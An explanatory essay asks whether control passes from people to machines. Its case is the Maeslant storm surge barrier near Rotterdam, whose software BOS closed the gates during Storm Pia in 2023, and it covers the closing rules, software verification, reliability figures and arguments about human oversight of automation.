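# Does control pass from people to machines when flood barriers and other automatic systems make the decisions?

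## Flood barriers and the meanings of control

A storm surge barrier is a movable barrier that normally stays open for ships and water and closes when the sea threatens to flood the land behind it. The Maeslant barrier, one of six in the Netherlands, guards the New Waterway, the channel between the port of Rotterdam and the North Sea. Since the late 1990s, a computer has decided when its gates close. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch government agency that owns and runs the barrier, keeps a team on hand during storms, but according to the agency's *Maeslant Barrier*, closing the gates requires no human intervention.

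*Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024) describes hour by hour how this arrangement worked during Storm Pia on 21 December 2023. At about 01:00 the barrier's software, BOS (from the Dutch for "decision and support system"), paged the members of the operational team. Two hours later they were in place on both banks and at the smaller Hartel barrier nearby, and BOS forecast that the barrier would close at 20:10. The port received a first warning at 12:10 and a request to stop shipping at 16:30. The signals for ships turned red at 18:30. The two gates floated out into the channel at 20:10, as forecast, and by about 21:30 both lay on the bottom.

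BOS ran the whole operation. The team was there to watch, and to step in if the software broke down or seemed about to make a wrong decision. It did not need to step in. Ships were moving again by five the next morning, and the team disbanded an hour later, "tired but satisfied", as its leader, Don de Bake, put it. The barrier had closed twice before in a storm, but never at its normal closing level.

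A computer closed the sea route to Rotterdam for about ten hours, and no official gave the order. This raises the question of whether anyone had lost control. The same question arises wherever a public body lets software make decisions that officials once made. The barrier is a good example because the decision is simple to state and the stakes are easy to see.

### Why the barriers exist

A storm surge is the extra height that wind and low air pressure add to the tide. On the evening of 31 January 1953, a force 10 north-westerly storm drove a surge onto the Dutch coast at spring tide, when high water is at its highest. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Dutch storm surge barriers* (2025), the sea broke through the dykes of the south-west in more than 150 places, flooded about 150,000 hectares and killed 1,836 people. *Overview storm surge barriers* (2018), a survey by the Dutch water research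 institute Deltares, puts the deaths at 1,853.

Johan van Veen, an engineer who joined Rijkswaterstaat in 1929, had found that many dykes in the region were too low to withstand a severe storm, and had warned the state. His superiors ignored his reports, and he began writing in an engineering journal as "Dr. Cassandra". *The history of the Delta Works*, from the Watersnoodmuseum, the museum of the 1953 flood, adds that a commission he sat on published its plan for new dams two days before the disaster.

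Within three weeks of the flood the government appointed a Delta Committee, with Van Veen as secretary. Its main idea was to shorten the coast by building dams and barriers across the sea inlets. This would turn hundreds of kilometres of irregular, dyke-lined shore into a front of about 80 kilometres, which the committee judged cheaper and more effective than raising every dyke. The resulting structures are called the Delta Works. The New Waterway and the Western Scheldt had to stay open because the ports of Rotterdam and Antwerp depended on them.

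For the New Waterway, the plan relied on dykes along the banks. Later calculations showed that these were too low, and raising them would have meant sacrificing buildings and historic town centres. According to Deltares, it would also have cost €150 million more and taken ten years longer. In 1988 the government chose a movable barrier instead and held a design competition. According to Watersnoodmuseum's *Maeslant Storm Surge Barrier*, the barrier had to close at 3 metres above sea level, close no more than once or twice in ten years, and neither narrow the channel nor limit the height of ships. The winning design has two hollow gates, each 210 metres long, which rest in docks on the banks. To close the channel they float out, fill with water and sink.

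Before anyone wrote the software, those demands had set the water level at Rotterdam that would force the port to stop, and roughly how often that would happen.

### Two ways to be wrong

Unlike a dyke, a movable flood barrier requires a decision on the night of a storm. That decision has to rest on a forecast, because clearing the ships and moving the gates takes hours. Whoever makes it can err by closing the barrier when the water would have stayed low enough anyway, or by leaving it open when the water will rise too high.

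An unnecessary closure costs money, traps river water and can damage the gates. About 300 ships pass the barrier each day, and a closure costs the port €10 million a day, according to DutchNews' *Rotterdam’s massive storm surge barrier passes its annual test* (2023). The Rhine and the Meuse keep flowing while the gates are shut, and the water behind the barrier rises approximately in proportion to the inflow, according to Bakker, Rovers and Mooyaart (2025) in *Storm Surge Clusters, Multi-Peak Storms and Their Effect on the Performance*. When the Rhine is very high, the barrier closes earlier, at low water, to leave room for the river water. During Pia, the river side stood higher than the sea by about two in the morning, and the gates had to come up again. The gates can also be damaged if they land roughly on the sill. Bakker and colleagues estimate that repairs would take from several weeks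 to a year, so an unnecessary closure could leave the region less protected against storms later that winter.

If the barrier fails to close when the sea is high enough, a city could flood. Bakker and colleagues estimate that the barrier protects more than 1.5 million people, and some of the land around Rotterdam lies more than six metres below sea level. Dutch law therefore requires the failure probability, the chance that the barrier fails when a closure is needed, to be below 1 in 100.

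Any change that makes one of these errors rarer tends to make the other more common. The barrier normally closes when the forecast exceeds 3 metres above NAP at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, further inland. NAP is the Dutch reference level for heights and is close to average North Sea level. Deltares expected closures under this rule once in seven to ten years. A spokesman for the barrier told DutchNews that a level of 2.65 metres occurs every two years, so lowering the 3-metre threshold by 35 centimetres would make closures much more frequent.

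Let *p* be the chance that an open barrier would let the city flood, *D* the damage from such a flood, and *C* the full cost of closing. If the gates work, closing has the lower expected cost whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*D*. If a flood would do a thousand times as much harm as a closure, shutting the port is justified when the chance of a flood is above one in a thousand. The barrier's rule contains only water levels, so the people who chose those levels had to weigh the harms and probabilities themselves. Deltares describes the result as a compromise between flooding in the towns and hindrance to shipping.

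For Storm Pia, government forecasters predicted that the water at Rotterdam would reach 3.00 metres with the barrier open, exactly the closing level. Their forecasts for the main stations along the coast ranged from 3 centimetres too low to 58 too high, within the 65 centimetres that their own standard allows. The water at Rotterdam reached 2.44 metres behind the closed gates. That reading does not show how high it would have risen with the barrier open, but the sea at Hoek van Holland peaked 3 centimetres above the forecast, which suggests that the closing was not a false alarm. A needless closing can look like a success for the same reason, whereas a missed one would be obvious the next day.

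The Dutch barriers differ in who makes this decision. People decide at the Hollandsche IJssel barrier, the oldest. People also decide at the Eastern Scheldt barrier, but if they fail to act, an automatic system shuts the gates based on measured water levels. At the Maeslant barrier, the computer decides and people serve as the backup, which Deltares explains is meant to reduce the chance of human failure.

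### Five meanings of control

People who know the barrier well use or imply the word "control" in different senses. Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, who wrote about the software project in 1999, define BOS as the system that controls the barrier. In an October 2026 interview in EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026), Harold van Waveren, a senior flood-safety adviser at Rijkswaterstaat, described "a very large robot" that does the opening and closing without human involvement. He also said that staff could ignore the software, "pull the plug" so to speak, and close the barrier by hand. These two statements are consistent because the robot makes the decision but people can take it back.

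At least five things go by the name of control, and it helps to keep them apart.

**Setting the rule** is choosing the conditions under which a system acts. At the Maeslant barrier people have done this quite openly. For the storm season of 2007 they lowered the closing level to 2.60 metres, because the barrier had been in service for ten years and had never closed in a storm. Rijkswaterstaat lowered it again for storm Eleanor in January 2018, as Dutch Water Sector reported. (DutchNews gives 2.65 metres for both occasions.)

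**Deciding the case** means judging on a given night whether those conditions are met and giving the order. In 2018 people picked the number and the computer applied it to the storm. When people decide the case, they can also depart from the rule. The Eastern Scheldt barrier is allowed to close only against storm surges, but in September 1998 people closed it after extreme rain, at the request of a regional water board that needed somewhere to pump the water. Deltares records that the closure led to discussions among the authorities. The dispute is partly about whether this freedom is a strength or a weakness.

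**Stepping in** means stopping, overruling or replacing an automatic decision while doing so can still make a difference. Timing is the most important part of this definition. During Pia, five hours passed between the request to stop shipping and the moment both gates lay on the bottom, so a team that noticed only at high tide that the barrier had failed to close would have been too late.

**Understanding the system** means knowing how it reaches its decisions well enough to predict them and recognise bad ones. Without this understanding, a person with the authority to overrule a computer may not know when to do so.

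**Answering for the result** is the duty to explain what happened, put it right and take the blame. Someone can have this duty without having made the decision. Whether a person or a machine gives the order to close, Rijkswaterstaat is responsible for operating and maintaining the barrier, and Dutch water law requires the barrier's reliability to be shown again every five years.

A thermostat shows that setting a rule, deciding each case and stepping in can be separate powers. The householder sets the rule, say 19 degrees, and the device decides many times a day whether to switch the heating on or off. Few people could explain how it works, but hardly anyone feels that control of the house has passed to it, because a turn of the dial reverses any decision at once. If a landlord fixes the setting and locks the cover, the device works exactly as before, but the landlord has taken from the tenant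 both the power to set the rule and the means of stepping in.

A fire door is nearly the reverse. In many offices, magnets hold the corridor doors open, and when the alarm goes off, the current stops and the doors swing shut. Nobody in the corridor set that rule or judges whether the smoke is serious, yet anyone who looks at the mechanism can understand it. A person can still push the door open to get out, but the door would be of little use if someone had to give permission before it closed. If a caretaker has wedged it open, the caretaker and the building's owner will have to answer for what follows, though neither decided anything during the fire.

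The Maeslant barrier resembles a thermostat in that the rule's owner can change it, and a fire door in that its designers wanted it to act without waiting for someone to decide. But its mistakes can do far more harm than leaving a room cold, and its workings are too complex to understand at a glance. On the night of Storm Pia, people had set the rule, a computer decided whether to close the barrier, a team stood ready to step in, and a government agency would have had to answer for a flood. It is harder to tell from the outside how well anyone on duty understood what the computer was doing.

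People draw three conclusions about such arrangements. Some hold that control stays with the people who write the rules, since the software only carries out what they chose. Others hold that control passes to the machine in practice, whatever formal powers people keep. A third view is that the computer changed less than either side supposes, because the institution was a bureaucracy and already worked like a machine.

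## How the Rotterdam barrier decides to close

During Storm Pia, BOS paged the operational team about nine hours before the government's forecasters issued their final figure for the water level at Rotterdam. BOS makes its own forecast, so it did not depend on that figure. According to van der Linden's *Actieplan hoogwater buitendijks gebied Maassluis* (2021), the high-water plan of a town just inland of the barrier, BOS recalculates the expected level every ten minutes from the weather forecast, the past 24 hours' weather, and measured and predicted winds. Arie de Gelder, a deputy leader of the barrier's technical specialists, explained in H2O's *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007) that BOS also calculates the flow of the Rhine and the Meuse.

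BOS closes the barrier if it forecasts that, with the barrier open, the water would rise above 3.00 metres at Rotterdam or 2.90 metres at Dordrecht. Zijderveld and colleagues report that during Pia the forecasters expected only 2.40 metres at Dordrecht, so the forecast for Rotterdam alone triggered the closure. The forecasters expected 3.00 metres at Rotterdam, which equals the limit but does not exceed it, so BOS's own forecast must have been slightly higher.

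BOS had time to repeat its calculation about 115 times between the call to the team and the departure of the gates. A new result could have changed the closing time or cancelled the closure, but neither happened because the forecasts stayed fairly constant that day.

### From the first alarm to the open channel

De Gelder told H2O that BOS summons the team when the forecast for Rotterdam reaches 2.60 metres, well before it closes the barrier. After that, its actions depend on how close the high water is. *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods* (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, 2022) describes the "script", the part of BOS that contains the rules on when and how to operate the barrier. The script divides a storm into phases, and some of these into smaller ones. In the part that Goorden and colleagues modelled, BOS moves from rest to a mobilised state, then to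 an alert, and then to blocking the channel. It can return to rest if a new forecast no longer shows extreme water.

Under the Maassluis plan, the computer warns the port's coordination centre at least six hours before the barrier closes. The centre warns ships two hours later, and shipping stops two hours before closing. During Pia, the first warning went out eight hours ahead, but the signals turned red an hour and forty minutes before the gates moved, which was later than planned.

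Before BOS lets water into the docks where the gates rest, it sends the port a message that it is about to block the channel, and the port is supposed to confirm. Goorden and colleagues at first thought this confirmation was required, so in their mathematical model of the rules, the water in the dock could rise only after the port had answered. Experts on the barrier told them that if no answer arrives within a set time, BOS issues a warning and carries on. The corrected model lets the water rise once BOS has sent the message, even if the port has not confirmed it.

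The port therefore cannot keep the barrier open by not responding. This rule makes sense because a storm that threatens Rotterdam may also cut the connection to the port, and a city should not flood because of a broken line. But the rule also lets BOS start closing the channel without confirmation that anyone has stopped the ships, so somebody has to notice the warning and check.

Rijkswaterstaat's *BESW 2030* (2025), a briefing for companies that might renew the control equipment, sets out what happens next:

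1. Valves let water into the docks until it stands as high as the water in the channel. The hollow gates begin to float.
2. The dock doors open.
3. Machinery on the banks drives the two gates out into the channel.
4. Water flows into the gates at a controlled rate, so that they stay level as they sink to the sill on the bottom.

According to the Maassluis plan, filling a dock takes six and a half minutes, but the docks stay full throughout the storm season, so this step is already done if the barrier has to close then. The plan allows two and a half hours from when the gates start to move until they reach the sill. During Pia, the gates took about an hour and twenty minutes.

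Sinking the gates evenly is difficult. Each gate contains thirteen compartments and about 35 pumps, according to *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw* (Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, 2024), and a single closure produces measurements of 6,400 quantities.

To reopen the channel, pumps empty the gates until they float, and machinery pulls them back into their docks. The dock doors then close, and the water in the docks returns to its resting level. This also has to happen on time. During Pia, the river rose higher than the sea and began to push against the gates from the inland side. Both gates were afloat about two hours later and back in their docks half an hour after that.

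### The machines below BOS and the people beside them

BOS sends commands to other control systems, which operate the pumps and gates. It runs on two fault-tolerant computers, according to CGI, the IT company that manages it. The most important of the systems it commands is BESW, which handles most of the automation at the Maeslant barrier, including the pumps, valves and dock doors. BESL controls the machinery that moves the gates in and out. BESH does the equivalent work at the Hartel barrier, which closes together with the Maeslant barrier.

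BOS issues a command, then waits for the control system to report that it has carried it out before issuing the next one. This continues until the barrier is shut. Tom Dullemond, a technician who had worked at the barrier since its construction, described the process to H2O after the closure of 2007.

BESW consists of small industrial computers in the control buildings, at the giant ball joints on which the gates turn, and inside the gates. They follow simple rules. In Rijkswaterstaat's example, if a switch detects a high water level, the computer turns on the pump. The computers in the control buildings coordinate the others. Those at the joints raise and lower the hinge, and those in the gates handle sinking and floating. BOS therefore does almost everything that resembles judgement, such as weighing a forecast or choosing a time.

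In November 2007 nearly twenty people worked at the barrier in three teams: one for hydraulics, one of technical specialists and one to take decisions. Rijkswaterstaat, a state agency, was in charge at the time, while the consortium that had built the barrier did the work. Rijkswaterstaat's *Aankondiging van een wijziging meerjarig onderhoud van de stormvloedkeringen Maeslantkering en Hartelkering*, a notice of a change to the maintenance contract, provided for two members of the operational team from October 2023 to April 2025.

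The team can see the state of the barrier on a BESW computer screen, which Rijkswaterstaat describes as being for information. To step in, they use a separate panel of buttons. Rijkswaterstaat's information page for the team also links to the models behind BOS, to predictions with the barrier open and closed, and to a tool that gives the chance of the water exceeding any level the user enters. The closing rule doesn't use this probability, because it responds only to a water level.

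An automatic closure uses none of this equipment. In November 2025, companies interested in replacing BESW asked why the operators' screen did not count in the calculation of the system's failure probability. Rijkswaterstaat's *Verslag 2e Marktconsultatie project BESW* (2025) explains that when BOS closes the barrier, its orders do not pass through the screen layer. The supplier must still show that a fault in the screen cannot disturb the controls underneath it. If every screen went dark during a storm, the barrier should therefore close as usual, but the people in the control room would find it much harder to judge whether it was closing correctly.

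### How engineers built BOS

The computer was meant to make fewer mistakes than people, so its builders had to give reasons to believe it would. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) describes how they did so.

Rijkswaterstaat supplied the requirements, a hydraulic research institute supplied the models that predict water levels, and the software company CMG wrote the program for a fixed price and by a fixed deadline, both of which it met. The project took three years and about 25 person-years of work, and BOS came into full operation in October 1998, a year after the barrier was ready. The program had 450,000 lines of code, written in a safe subset of C++. The engineers also wrote 20,000 lines of formal specification, which describes software in mathematical notation precise enough for a machine to check.

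Hardly anyone on the project had experience with such methods. The engineers looked into them because an international safety standard highly recommended them, along with independent testers and systematic reviews, for software in its most critical category. They chose two notations, partly because free tools existed for both.

**Z** uses set theory and logic to describe the conditions that must hold before a function runs and the result it must produce. Goorden and colleagues reproduce a simplified example for sending commands to the barrier. It requires the task's name to belong to a permitted set, excludes one value from that set, adds a further condition, and defines the message that BOS must send.

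**Promela** is a language for describing programs that run side by side and exchange messages. A tool named Spin works through the sequences of events that could occur in a Promela model, looking for deadlocks, in which programs wait for each other forever, and livelocks, in which they keep running without making progress. CMG used Spin to check how BOS communicates with the outside world and how its modules interact. Spin exposed significant errors in early designs, and later checks found no deadlocks or livelocks.

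The engineers applied different levels of rigour to different parts of the system. For less critical parts, such as the graphical display, they added some mathematical notation to an ordinary description. They gave most modules a full formal description. They derived properties of the design by mathematical reasoning only for very small parts, and they did not completely prove any line of the program correct. Programmers wrote the code by hand from the specifications, with instructions not to add their own interpretations.

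When the engineers translated the original description of BOS into mathematics, they had to resolve many ambiguities, omissions and mistakes, and they found more errors this way than by checking the finished specifications. The tool for Z could detect misused symbols and mismatched data types, but not combinations of circumstances that no rule covered, so people had to look for those by hand. The client mostly read the ordinary-language explanations that accompanied the formulas.

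Chaudron and colleagues report that most project members thought BOS was better than it would have been without formal methods. This judgement comes from interviews, and CMG built no second version for comparison. Still, most of the problems turned up in modules with no formal specification, or a hasty one.

According to Goorden and colleagues, nobody formalised the script, even though it contains all the decision rules. Its specification is ordinary text that typically lists the steps in their intended order without explaining why they come in that order. When Goorden and colleagues tried to turn part of the script into a mathematical model, they often had to ask experts on BOS why one step came before another. Sometimes the reason was obvious, as with the dock doors, which must wait until the water in the dock is high enough. But it was unclear from the documents whether BOS may order the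 water in the dock to be lowered again before it has finished rising.

The model eventually contained 19 components and 95 requirements. In a few seconds, a computer used it to derive a controller that satisfies every requirement across about eight million possible states. This was a trial for a future redesign, and the BOS in use today does not contain the controller. A controller derived this way reproduces any mistake in its requirements. If the 95 had included the mistaken one about the port's confirmation, the computer would have produced a controller mathematically guaranteed to wait for the port's answer.

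The formal methods provide good evidence that the parts of BOS communicate properly, but much weaker evidence that its rules lead to the right decision in a storm that nobody imagined. For confidence in the rules, Rijkswaterstaat relies on tests, reviews and experience.

### Three closures in a storm

The Maeslant barrier has rarely closed in a real storm. It first did so on the evening of 8 November 2007. The second closure was on 3 January 2018, during storm Eleanor, when Rijkswaterstaat closed all five of its large barriers at once for the first time. The third was during storm Pia, in December 2023.

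Accounts differ on whether the two earlier closures, in 2007 and 2018, were automatic. H2O called the 2007 closure the work of a computer, and Dutch Water Sector described the 2018 closure as fully automated. Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, one of whom works at Rijkswaterstaat, write that the barrier first closed automatically during Pia, and that every earlier closure was either a test or the result of operator intervention. Both descriptions are defensible, because people had lowered the closing level beforehand and BOS then applied the new level. Zijderveld and colleagues are the most careful, calling the closure during Pia the first automatic one *at the normal closing level*.

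The 2007 change covered a whole storm season, and nobody could know whether a suitable storm would come. People set the rule and left BOS to decide whether a particular storm met it. In 2018, however, the storm was already on its way, and Rijkswaterstaat wanted to test the barrier in rough weather. If people know roughly what the forecast will be and move the limit below it, they have also decided that the barrier will close, even though a computer gives the order.

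The lower limit may have made less difference in 2007 than in 2018. H2O reports a level of 3.16 metres on the seaward side of the barrier during the 2007 storm, slightly above the 3.13 metres that Zijderveld and colleagues report for Hoek van Holland during Pia. The 2007 storm could have come close to triggering a closure under the normal rule. But that rule is based on water levels at Rotterdam and Dordrecht, which also depend on the rivers and on how long the surge lasts.

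By the end of 2026 the normal rule had therefore produced one closure in about 29 years. Deltares expected one every seven to ten years, which would have meant three or four. With events this rare, the shortfall could easily be chance.

There seem to have been no storm closures since Pia. When two storms struck in quick succession in October 2026, the water at Vlaardingen, between the barrier and Rotterdam, rose to 2.37 metres, about 40 centimetres above a quay. Guido de Jong, a brewer there, told Hart van Nederland's *40 centimeter water boven kade in Vlaardingen* (2026) that the trouble starts at 2.20 metres and that he had again brought out the sandbags, flood boards and pumps. Because the barrier's closing level is 3 metres, cellars on that quay can get wet even when the barrier works as intended.

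Even without a storm, Rijkswaterstaat closes the barrier once a year as a test, shortly before the storm season. The September 2026 test was due to stop shipping from 12:50 on a Saturday until 04:25 the next morning, according to WOS's *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil*.

### How often the barrier may fail

Since 1997 the barrier has closed about thirty times, including tests. Even if all these closures had gone perfectly, they would be weak evidence of its reliability. If the barrier fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* closures in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Thirty perfect closures would still be compatible with a failure probability of 1 in 11 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out a failure probability worse than 1 in 100, Rijkswaterstaat would need about 300 perfect closures, and to rule out one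 worse than 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000.

The reliability figures for the barrier are therefore requirements or calculations, and they do not all agree. Most cover only BOS, but *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (2006), an official study of the land behind the barrier, gives a figure for the whole barrier.

| What the figure covers | Failing to close | Failing to open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
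| BOS, requirement | under 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in 100,000 | Chaudron and colleagues |
| BOS, requirement | under 1 in 100,000 | under 1 in 100,000 | Goorden and colleagues |
| BOS, requirement | at most 1 in 100,000 | not stated | CGI |
| BOS, reliability according to its supplier | under 1 in 20,000 per operation | not stated separately | CGI |
| Whole barrier, analysis for the winter of 2006–07 | at most 1 in 100 | not stated | *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* |
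| Whole barrier, legal norm | 1 in 100 | not stated | Dutch law |

Chaudron and colleagues say their figure for opening is stricter than the one for closing because pressure from the inland side could destroy the whole barrier if the gates stayed shut while the river rose behind them. Rotterdam would then be exposed to every storm until engineers had repaired or replaced the barrier, whereas a failure to close exposes the city to one storm.

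The sources differ by a factor of ten on how often BOS may fail to close the barrier. This is odd, because Goorden and colleagues take their figure partly from a 2001 article by Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, who had given the higher figure two years earlier. The two figures might express the same requirement, one per closure and the other per year. If the barrier has to close once in ten years, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per closure amounts to 1 in 100,000 per year. That is only a guess, and it does not fit CGI's figure, which is per decision, not per year.

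CGI claims an actual reliability of more than 99.995 per cent per operation, or fewer than one failure in 20,000. That would satisfy the 1999 requirement but would not by itself establish that the system meets the stricter one. As the supplier, CGI has an interest in reporting a high figure, and it concedes that nobody could demonstrate the required reliability by testing, because the tests would take at least 2,000 years.

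For the barrier as a whole, the disagreement hardly matters. When a closure needs several parts to work and each rarely fails, the total failure probability is roughly the sum of the separate ones:

*p*(barrier) ≈ *p*(BOS) + *p*(everything else).

The law allows a total failure probability of 0.01. BOS accounts for 0.0001 of this by the higher estimate and 0.00001 by the lower, or 1% and 0.1% of the total. If either figure is right, nearly all the permitted risk lies with the pumps, valves, doors and control systems that carry out the decision. However, estimates for software are less reliable than those for pumps. For the successor to BESW, Rijkswaterstaat intends to use an assessment method that it admits is partly subjective, and it will bring in an independent firm to apply the method consistently.

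The legal norm of 1 in 100 is the chance of failure allowed each time the barrier needs to close, though people sometimes mistake such a number for a chance per year. With one closure every seven to ten years, the norm permits one failure in roughly 700 to 1,000 years. If rising seas doubled the number of closures, the same norm would permit failures twice as often.

A failed closure would endanger Rotterdam's polders only if the surge were high enough to overtop or break the dykes as well. According to the Maassluis plan, if the water passes 3.10 metres because the barrier has failed or closed too late, a neighbourhood on the river side of the town's main dyke would probably flood. The mayor might have to order an evacuation, with buses waiting at the lock in the dyke. The plan describes this as fairly unlikely.

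The Maeslant barrier, which a computer operates, has a less strict norm than the Hollandsche IJssel barrier, which people operate. The law used to allow the Hollandsche IJssel barrier one failure in 200 closures, but a decree in the Staatscourant (2025), the Dutch government gazette, tightened this to one in 1,500, which is fifteen times as strict as the Maeslant norm. Automating the decision may remove one source of failure, but the gates still have to move, and that depends on maintenance. In October 2026 EenVandaag reported that the safety of the country's storm surge barriers had declined over the previous two years and that Rijkswaterstaat had rated their condition "moderate" for the first time.

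## The case that control stays with people

Arthur Samuel, an engineer who had written a program that learned to play draughts, argued in the journal *Science* in September 1960 that machines have no purposes of their own. He was replying to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) had rejected the idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", Samuel wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. In his view, a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what somebody put into it. He argued that any intention it seems to have belongs to the programmer, or follows from the programmer's intentions by rules that the programmer supplied.

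BOS has many of these derived intentions. For example, it will not open the dock doors until the water in the dock is high enough. People in Rotterdam don't care about the dock's water level for its own sake, but engineers worked out that the gates must float before they can move, and that they must move to keep the city dry.

Samuel (1981) held the same view two decades later, in comments on Wiener's 1952 essay. Wiener had described the danger of machines as that of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and had denied that they had an independent will. Samuel thought this was still true of the much more powerful computers of 1981, and in one draft complained of people who blamed the computer for human failings. On this view, if BOS leaves Rotterdam open to a flood, somebody chose a bad rule, wrote a bad forecasting model or neglected a worn-out part.

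Samuel's argument shows that BOS is not a rival to the people in the control room, but not that those people are in control. A flooding river has no will either, yet people don't control it. Samuel also argued that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Many philosophers accept something close to the second, since human actions have causes like everything else. The case therefore needs evidence that people direct what the barrier does.

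### What people can do to the barrier

People chose the closing level and have lowered it twice. They also check the machinery with a monthly test and a full closure every year, according to *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023), a review by Adviescollege ICT-toetsing (AcICT), the Dutch government's independent advisory council on large public IT projects.

People can also replace the machinery and decide what should run the gates. Computable's *Logica beheert ict Europoortkering tot 2028* (2011) reported that a maintenance contract Rijkswaterstaat signed that year included a new central computer and much of the communications equipment. Rijkswaterstaat later planned to replace both the hardware and the software of BESL and BESH, the systems that move the Maeslant gates and run the Hartel barrier. It budgeted just over €32 million for this, including fifteen years of maintenance.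 AcICT, a panel of reviewers, objected that the old software had a good record and that new software would still have to prove itself. According to Computable, the minister, Mark Harbers, then told parliament of a decision to move the existing software to new hardware instead.

An owner has less of this freedom when only one firm can do the work. Rijkswaterstaat awarded the 2011 contract without a competition because only its regular supplier could provide the necessary knowledge at short notice.

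None of these powers involves making the decision on the night of a storm, but defenders of this view think that doesn't matter, because people can exercise control at more than one level. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with horses, which people learned to direct through reins, training and mutual trust. A rider who chooses the road and lets the horse find its footing still controls the journey, even though a horse, unlike BOS, has wishes of its own.

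### Ulysses and the closing level

In calm weather, people may have good reasons not to trust the decisions they would make in a storm. This is the reply to anyone who accepts the argument so far but still wants an official to make the final decision.

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the classic account of such reasons in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He does beg, and they obey the earlier order. For Elster, people bind themselves when they carry out one decision to make it more likely that they will carry out another later. The first decision has to set something going in the outside world, so a private resolution is not enough. The first decision must also be easier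 to take than the second would have been without it.

The closing rule lets people decide in advance when the barrier should close. It is fairly easy to agree on a 3-metre threshold in an office in July, compared with deciding to shut Europe's largest port on a December evening when the forecast is 3.01 metres and ships are waiting. BOS, the barrier's automatic control system, carries out the earlier decision unless somebody intervenes.

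The rule guards against fear, hesitation and pressure from the port. Frightened officials might close the barrier for every bad storm, at great cost to the port and some risk to the gates. Hesitant ones might wait for a better forecast. During Storm Pia, a nervous decision-maker could have treated each of the 115 or so new forecasts as a reason to wait ten more minutes. The port might also press for delay, because its losses from a closure are certain and immediate, while a flood is only a possibility. With a fixed rule, the port and the towns behind the barrier can both argue their case when people set the closing level.

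The danger of pressure from the port is conjecture. The barrier has closed in so few storms that there has been little opportunity to observe such pressure. The nearest example is the closure of the Eastern Scheldt barrier in 1998 at a water board's request. That closure may well have been sensible, but it shows that people who decide case by case also receive requests for particular decisions.

Elster later became more cautious about applying the Ulysses story to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he stressed that people who write constitutions often bind others rather than themselves. The engineers and officials of the 1990s likewise bound the team on duty in 2023, and residents who had no say. The best reply is that the officials and engineers acted for the same public as the duty team, and that public can change the closing level through its government whenever the weather is calm.

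Rijkswaterstaat lowered the barrier's closing level in 2018 when a storm was already on its way, which is when a choice made in advance is supposed to hold. The change made closing more likely, so it did no harm. But an agency that can lower the level just before a storm may also be able to raise it. The software will apply whatever level it is given, so protecting the public's considered choice also requires rules about who may change the level, and when.

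Defenders of this case say that people remain in control because staff can overrule BOS, but also that BOS protects the public from what staff might do under pressure. These claims are in tension, because the more strictly BOS limits staff, the less they can step in. The actual arrangement is a compromise in which BOS changes what happens if people do nothing. The gates of the Maeslant barrier close if staff hesitate, whereas they would stay open at a barrier that people operate. Anyone who wants to keep the Maeslant gates open must deliberately act and answer for it.

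### One error in a thousand

The builders used a computer because they thought people would make too many mistakes. The barrier was allowed to fail no more than once in 1,000 closures, and the consortium that built it concluded in a 1989 document that closing should be completely automatic, according to Mooyaart's *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (2025).

Ten years later Chaudron and colleagues estimated the rate of that error. They wrote that normal people fail one time in a thousand at complex tasks "like deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it". They mention a careful failure analysis of manual control but cite no source for the number. CGI gives the same figure, calls it "scientifically proven" and applies it to making a decision, without mentioning the work of closing the gates. The two sources are not independent, because two of the 1999 paper's three authors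 worked for CMG, which later became Logica and then part of CGI. The figure can be traced no further than the company that supplied the automatic system.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is also suspiciously general. HEART, a method for estimating human error that the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams introduced in the 1980s, starts from an error rate of about 1 in 6 for complex tasks that demand a high level of understanding and skill, and about 1 in 2,500 for familiar, well-practised routines. It then raises these rates for conditions such as time pressure. One in 1,000 would be reasonable for an official who only has to compare a forecast with a limit and press a button, but very optimistic for one who also has to work out the forecast.

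Suppose that the figure is right. How much it matters depends on how much failure the rules allow:

| Allowance for failing to close | Share used by a person who fails 1 time in 1,000 | Share used by software that fails 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| BOS, 1999 requirement: 1 in 10,000 | ten times the allowance | all of it |
| Whole barrier, original requirement: 1 in 1,000 | all of it | a tenth |
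| Whole barrier, today's norm: 1 in 100 | a tenth | a hundredth |

Under the original requirement, the case for a computer was very strong, because the risk of human error would have used up the entire allowance for failure and left nothing for pumps, doors or power cuts. The designers had to divide that allowance into very small shares. The hydraulic drive and control system alone had to fail less than once in a million operations, according to *Failure Analysis of the Hydraulic Drive System in a Storm Surge Barrier* (2001).

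Under today's norm the difference is small. If a barrier with BOS fails exactly once in 100 closures, everything other than BOS contributes 0.0099 to the failure probability. Replacing BOS with a person gives

0.0099 + 0.001 = 0.0109,

or about 1 in 92. Van den Brink and de Goederen, in *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier*, estimate one closure in ten years. At that rate the barrier would fail once in about 920 years with a person deciding, compared with once in 1,000 years with BOS. Under the original requirement the same replacement would have nearly doubled the number of failures, from one in 10,000 years to one in about 5,300.

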